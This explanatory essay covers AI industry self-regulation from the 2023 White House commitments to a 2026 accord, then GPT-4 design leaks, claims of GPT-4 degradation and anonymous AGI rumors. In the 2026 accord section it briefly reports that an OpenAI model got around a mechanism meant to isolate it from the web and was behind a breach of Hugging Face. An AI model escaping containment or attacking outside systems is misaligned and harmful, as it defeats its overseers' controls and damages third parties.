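Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the pledges "toothless". Andrew Ng thought most of them were so vague that the companies could declare success without changing much. He made an exception for watermarking, because outsiders could check whether companies were doing it.

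Groups concerned with present harms also objected to the process. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), Amba Kak, who directed the AI Now Institute, said that closed-door talks with companies were not enough. She argued that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would never volunteer to act on because doing so might hurt their business. According to the same story, the pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, the center's Paul Scharre said the pledges were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules. The White House had written much the same in the agreement.

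### The Frontier Model Forum and the September signatories

On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that develops safety practices for the most capable models. Five days earlier, they had promised to set up or join such a body. Mowshowitz wrote that it "could be what we need" or could be empty talk. Meta and Amazon joined in May 2024.

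On 12 September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, but Musk's xAI never did.

The White House also changed the scope clause in September. The pledges now applied to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had already produced (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). This was an improvement because a smaller company such as Cohere might never have built a model that counted under the July wording, but now its next flagship would count even if it was far behind GPT-4.

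### Whether the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They then answered the questions for each of the 16 companies, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the answers. All four researchers settled the rest by discussion. They blamed much of the disagreement on the pledges' vague wording.

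The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Joining earlier may not have caused the difference, because the July group included the companies that already had the largest safety programs.

| Pledge | Average score |
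|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% |
| Weight security | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for weight security because it scores the software company Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. Weight security was the worst result with either average. Meta scored zero. It had less reason to guard weights it planned to publish, but the pledge also covers those weights before their release.

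The high score for watermarking is misleading because Wang and colleagues also gave the points to the half of the companies that built no models for producing sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%, still better than the companies did on any other pledge. This fits Ng's guess that a pledge works best when outsiders can check it. On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House list.

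These scores measure what companies disclosed, and only the sixth pledge required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security could score zero by not disclosing it. Wang and colleagues also scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was beyond the July frontier, so some of the zeros are not broken promises. The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it can't show that the pledges changed anyone's behavior. OpenAI came first even though it closed its Superalignment team during the period covered, because the rubric left out promises outside the White House agreement, such as the computing power OpenAI had promised that team.

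Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suit each company's business, and come with regular public reports so that outsiders can check them.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 six company leaders signed a new set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in July 2023, attended the White House lunch but did not sign. In 2023 Mowshowitz had doubted that Meta wanted an agreement, but Zuckerberg drafted the 2026 accord, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

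The one-page accord asks each company to have internal controls on its models, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to review the results. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already had many such controls, but that these sometimes failed. In August OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. That model was behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cyberattacks had been on the 2023 list of dangers to test for.

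Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It had no penalties and, at first, no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committees to hold a first review by that date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

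The accord improves on the 2023 pledges by naming who should check the companies and setting deadlines. But its four steps concern how a company supervises itself, and none corresponds to the earlier pledges on watermarks and public reports. The auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Unless the companies choose to publish them, outsiders will have the same difficulty as Wang and colleagues. Amodei called the accord a start, as Scharre had called the pledges three years earlier, and according to its text, the steps might later become law.

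### Open weights in 2026

Meta no longer publishes its best models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and LeCun left at the end of that year. Meta kept its newer Muse models closed until 15 October 2026, when it released the weights of one, Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights, more than eleven times as many as the largest Llama 2. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta intends to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

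This is closer to what Mowshowitz wanted in 2023 than to what LeCun wanted, although keeping the best model private also makes commercial sense. Open models have since gone well past the level at which Mowshowitz said he would worry more. No catastrophe on the scale he feared has followed, but that doesn't settle the question, because he was worried about what people might do with published weights years later.

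Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) limits its claim to US models. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, now publish the strongest open weights. LeCun's hope that a few American companies would not control all of AI has come true to that extent, mostly through companies that never signed either agreement. Mowshowitz had noticed in July 2023 that China's government was not among the 20 the White House had consulted about its pledges.

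## Leaks and rumors: GPT-4's design, Jimmy Apples and the claim of secret AGI

Meta published a long paper on how it had built Llama 2, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March without disclosing its size, structure or training data. AI Twitter spent much of the summer trying to work out these details. People passed around a leaked description of the model and accused OpenAI of secretly making GPT-4 worse. In September an anonymous account claimed that AGI already existed. The leaked description was probably close to the truth, but there was little evidence of a secret downgrade and almost none of AGI.

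### GPT-4's design

On 20 June George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters (weights) each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people were sharing such information but didn't want to say it aloud, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing, had hinted at the same thing a day earlier. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge found the story very plausible but still called it a rumor, because neither Hotz nor Chintala worked at OpenAI and Parakhin never confirmed it outright.

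The design Hotz described is called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used to produce every token. A mixture of experts replaces some parts of the model with several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for each token. The model can store a great deal this way while using only a fraction of its parameters for each token. The idea was nearly 30 years old, and Google had already used it to build large language models.

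On 10 July the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account for paying subscribers, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that their information came "from many sources" but named none. They also gave a technical reason to expect such a design. A dense model has to load all its parameters from memory for each new token, and they calculated that even eight Nvidia H100 chips could not run a trillion-parameter dense model at 33 tokens a second, about the speed of a very fast reader. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 to the public on older chips, so if the model was that large, it was very unlikely to be dense.

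By the next day the paywalled details were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. One surviving copy of the Twitter thread, *GPT-4's details are leaked*, gives GPT-4 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters, two of which work on each token. Another 55 billion parameters, which every token uses, handle attention, the process that relates each token to the others. The figures fit together:

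- In total, 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1,831 billion parameters, or about 1.83 trillion.
- In use at a time, 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion parameters.

These appear in the thread as 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. The thread's training figures are also consistent with them. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. For 277 billion parameters and the thread's 13 trillion tokens, that is 2.16 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the thread's figure of 2.15 × 10²⁵.

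This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever compiled the figures may have calculated some of them from the others, as a competent hoaxer would. The thread also mistakenly puts the work for one token at 560 trillion operations. Two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion.

The Decoder wrote that the new details confirmed most of what Hotz had said. The totals nearly match, since Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters make 1.76 trillion, but he had half as many experts, each twice as large. Two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion, so he may have heard a garbled version of the same description. Chintala's remark about information being passed around makes this more likely. If so, the two leaks count as one piece of evidence.

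The thread also mixed reporting with guesses. Its author marked the mixture of experts "Confirmed" without saying who had confirmed it, and thought it "so obvious" that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a hand-collected set of college textbooks. Patel and Wong claimed that OpenAI kept the design secret because competitors could copy it, not because of any danger to humanity. They may have been right, but knowing GPT-4's parameter count isn't enough to establish OpenAI's motive.

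Better support came in March 2024, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the company's annual conference that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024). Nvidia made the chips, so Huang was in a position to know, but the number had been public for eight months and he might have been repeating it. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, and The Decoder reported that both were mixtures of experts. That shows OpenAI uses the design, but not that GPT-4 used it. OpenAI seems never to have confirmed the leak. The total size and the general design are probably right, but details such as the number of experts are less certain.

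### Did GPT-4 get worse?

The leaked thread also offered an explanation to users who thought GPT-4 had declined. It suggested that OpenAI might be saving money with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This doesn't affect quality when done strictly, but the answers would get worse if OpenAI had set GPT-4 to accept drafts it would normally reject. The thread's author was not certain that OpenAI used the technique, and called the decline a "conspiracy theory". Many readers were less careful, and took OpenAI's denial that it had made GPT-4 worse as gaslighting.

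Readers were therefore ready to believe the prime-number study in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI still offered to programmers. Both versions received the same 500 numbers and were told to think step by step. The older GPT-3.5 improved on this test between March and June, while GPT-4 seemed to get much worse.

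All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor repeated it with 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They made each number by multiplying two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that none could be identified as composite from its last digit. The March version classified almost every number as prime, and the June version classified almost every number as composite.

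Narayanan and Kapoor explained the change by distinguishing what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model gets its abilities from months of expensive initial training, which companies don't repeat. They often adjust its behavior afterward with cheaper training called fine-tuning. OpenAI could easily have changed GPT-4's habitual answer through fine-tuning without any loss of ability. The study's programming test had a similar flaw. It failed any answer that included text besides the code, and the June version had started adding explanations. *AI #22* pointed out that with the extra text removed, the June version's code had improved.

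Zaharia replied on Twitter that the result with composite numbers was "very cool". But he said it was a step backward if the model answered before reasoning, and that this could break products that relied on the old behavior. Narayanan agreed. Zaharia also confirmed that the study did not accuse OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose.

In a revised version that October, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The March score doesn't show that GPT-4 could check for factors, though the drop seems to vindicate them. They drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A program that labeled numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84%.

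The two teams even read the same answer differently. Asked about 19,997, the March version listed the primes it needed to try, then said that none of them divided it, without showing any division. Chen and colleagues count this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor say the model was only pretending to check, though they admit that the line between the two is unclear.

In a more informative test in the revised paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% for the March version to 35.2% for the June version, and the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. Without that request, the March version got about 27% right and the June version about 32%. The June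 version was no worse at answering directly, but it had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning when asked.

Users who had noticed a change were therefore partly right. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who often wrote about using AI, found that his old prompts now worked worse but that GPT-4 was fine once he adjusted them. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse overall. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, suspected that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He thought the bigger story might be that OpenAI changed its models without publishing release notes. With proper notes, users could have known about the change in June instead of guessing.

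### Jimmy Apples and "AGI has been achieved internally"

The pseudonymous account Jimmy Apples implied that it belonged to someone inside OpenAI. The Spectator's *Rishi Sunak is too late* (2023) gives the fullest history of the account. On 4 March 2023 it correctly predicted that GPT-4 would come out on 14 March. In April it said that AGI would arrive by 2025. It also mentioned Gobi and Arrakis, codenames for unreleased OpenAI models, and posted a photo of a receipt from a restaurant opposite the company's headquarters.

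On 18 September the Jimmy Apples account posted "AGI has been achieved internally". Most people who saw the post didn't believe it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. Within about a week the account was gone, and a thread on Reddit's r/singularity discussed its disappearance. Sam Altman commented in the thread, repeating the claim about AGI word for word. It was his first Reddit comment in seven years, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman teases AGI*.

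The comment spread much further than the original post. DailyAI reported that Altman soon edited it to say that he was "just memeing" and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment". Some people accused him of trolling at a time when others were seriously worried about AI. The Rundown AI noted that a couple of hours later, news broke that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of up to $90 billion, and wondered if that was a coincidence. It may well have been, since the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

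### Was the account an insider?

Two days after Altman's joke, Jorterder (2023) argued on LessWrong, in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, that the account was "a credible insider". A commenter objected that its successes were either poorly documented or easily explained by a trick that sports fans use on Twitter. The account deleted its posts every few months, so the evidence for its early predictions was mostly other people's copies. The commenter also recalled a claim that GPT-5, with 125 trillion parameters, had finished training in October 2022. That claim was almost certainly false. It would have made GPT-5 about 70 times the leaked size of GPT-4, and former employees later told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had meant a different model, Orion, to be GPT-5.

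An anonymous account can look like an insider's by making many predictions and deleting the ones that fail. Suppose there are 1,000 such accounts, of which 10 belong to insiders who are nearly always right. The other 990 are guessing, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time. Every account makes ten predictions about different events and deletes its misses. A guesser's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so about 645 guessers end up showing only correct predictions, as do the 10 insiders. A reader who finds one of these 655 accounts has about a 1.5% chance of having found an insider, hardly better than the 1% chance from picking any account at random. If nobody deleted anything, the reader could see that most guessers were wrong at least nine times out of ten.

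This explains a correct release date much better than a correct codename, because there are few plausible dates, while nobody is likely to guess "Gobi" in ten tries. The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that the account had mentioned Gobi months before the press did. If that is right, whoever ran the account probably had some access to information from inside OpenAI, perhaps secondhand.

Even so, knowing a codename doesn't show that someone knows AGI exists. Many people, including staff at partner companies, can hear a codename and repeat it without knowing anything about the model. To know that OpenAI had AGI, someone would need to have seen the system at work or reliable test results, and would need a definition of AGI that others accepted. A real insider can also be joking, as Altman was when he posted the same sentence.

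### What the press reported about Gobi and Arrakis

On the day of the AGI post, The Information reported that OpenAI was racing Google to release models that handle both images and text. The report confirmed the name Gobi, a model that OpenAI was designing from the start to handle both and that might become GPT-5. But OpenAI had not begun to train it, according to The Decoder's summary in *OpenAI could answer Google's Gemini with GPT-Vision and "Gobi"*.

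Arrakis was an even worse candidate for AGI. In October, Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* that OpenAI's engineers had started work on it in late 2022, mainly to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and that the company had given up on launching it by the middle of 2023. Fortune added that the failure disappointed some executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, who had hoped OpenAI would produce new models quickly.

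Another anonymous leaker, FeltSteam, had described Arrakis very differently in posts that began in late August. FeltSteam said the model could produce images and video, made fewer things up than GPT-4, worked well as an autonomous agent and would come out in 2024. The Decoder reported these claims alongside the news of the cancellation. If The Information was right, OpenAI had already dropped the model when FeltSteam began promoting it.

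So the press confirmed the codenames, which were the best evidence that Jimmy Apples had inside information. The same reports weakened the AGI claim, because one of the two models did not exist yet and the other had failed. OpenAI could have had a third model that reporters hadn't heard of, but the account's earlier successes were no reason to think so.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on whether it would emerge before 2026 that a major AI lab had believed, before October 2023, that it had AGI (*Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*). The implied probability was about 30% around the time of the November 2023 reports on Q*, an OpenAI project that some people took for a breakthrough. It later fell to 10%, and by April 2025 it was 5%. No lab is known to have revealed such a belief by the deadline, so under the market's rules the answer should be No. The early figure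 overstates how many people believed the rumor, since one trader was betting on Yes because some people already considered GPT an AGI.

The account's April 2023 prediction of AGI by 2025 fared no better. Another forecasting site, Metaculus, hosted the question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025*, about whether any major lab would say that year that it had developed AGI. It resolved No. Nothing suggests that a lab developed AGI in secret, though one might have.

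### The rumor accounts after 2023

Jimmy Apples was back on Twitter by the start of November 2023. In early December the account speculated that OpenAI might release GPT-4.5 at the end of the month, according to The Decoder's *Rumors say OpenAI could release GPT-4.5 in December*. A screenshot of a GPT-4.5 price list soon circulated, and ChatGPT began telling some users that it was "gpt-4.5-turbo". Altman called the price list a fake, and chatbots often misstate which model they are. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, 14 months later than the account had suggested.

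An anonymous account loses little by making a wrong guess like this. It can delete the post, and since July 2023 Twitter had been paying large accounts for the attention their posts attracted. A bet on a prediction market is a better signal, because a wrong bet loses money and the trade stays on record, but it is also riskier for real insiders. OpenAI fired an employee for allegedly using confidential information to bet on such markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

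By 2026 rumors spread across the platform in a regular pattern. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how "leo", a leaker with 34,000 followers whom it calls reliable, posts a rumor and "Chubby", who has more than 130,000, picks it up. Investors, writers and company heads then add their own theories. Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article on GPT-4, was still taking part in August 2026, when he offered a theory about Anthropic's unreleased models. Jimmy Apples is not among the leakers Axios names.

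Some of the hype came from the companies themselves. In January 2025 another rumor that OpenAI had secretly built AGI went viral after some of the company's researchers posted excitedly about its progress. Their colleague Noam Brown complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and wrote that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence, according to The Decoder (2025). Altman had helped to spread the same rumor as a joke in September 2023. On 20 January 2025 he wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again", as Fortune (2025) reported. He said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and told his followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100.
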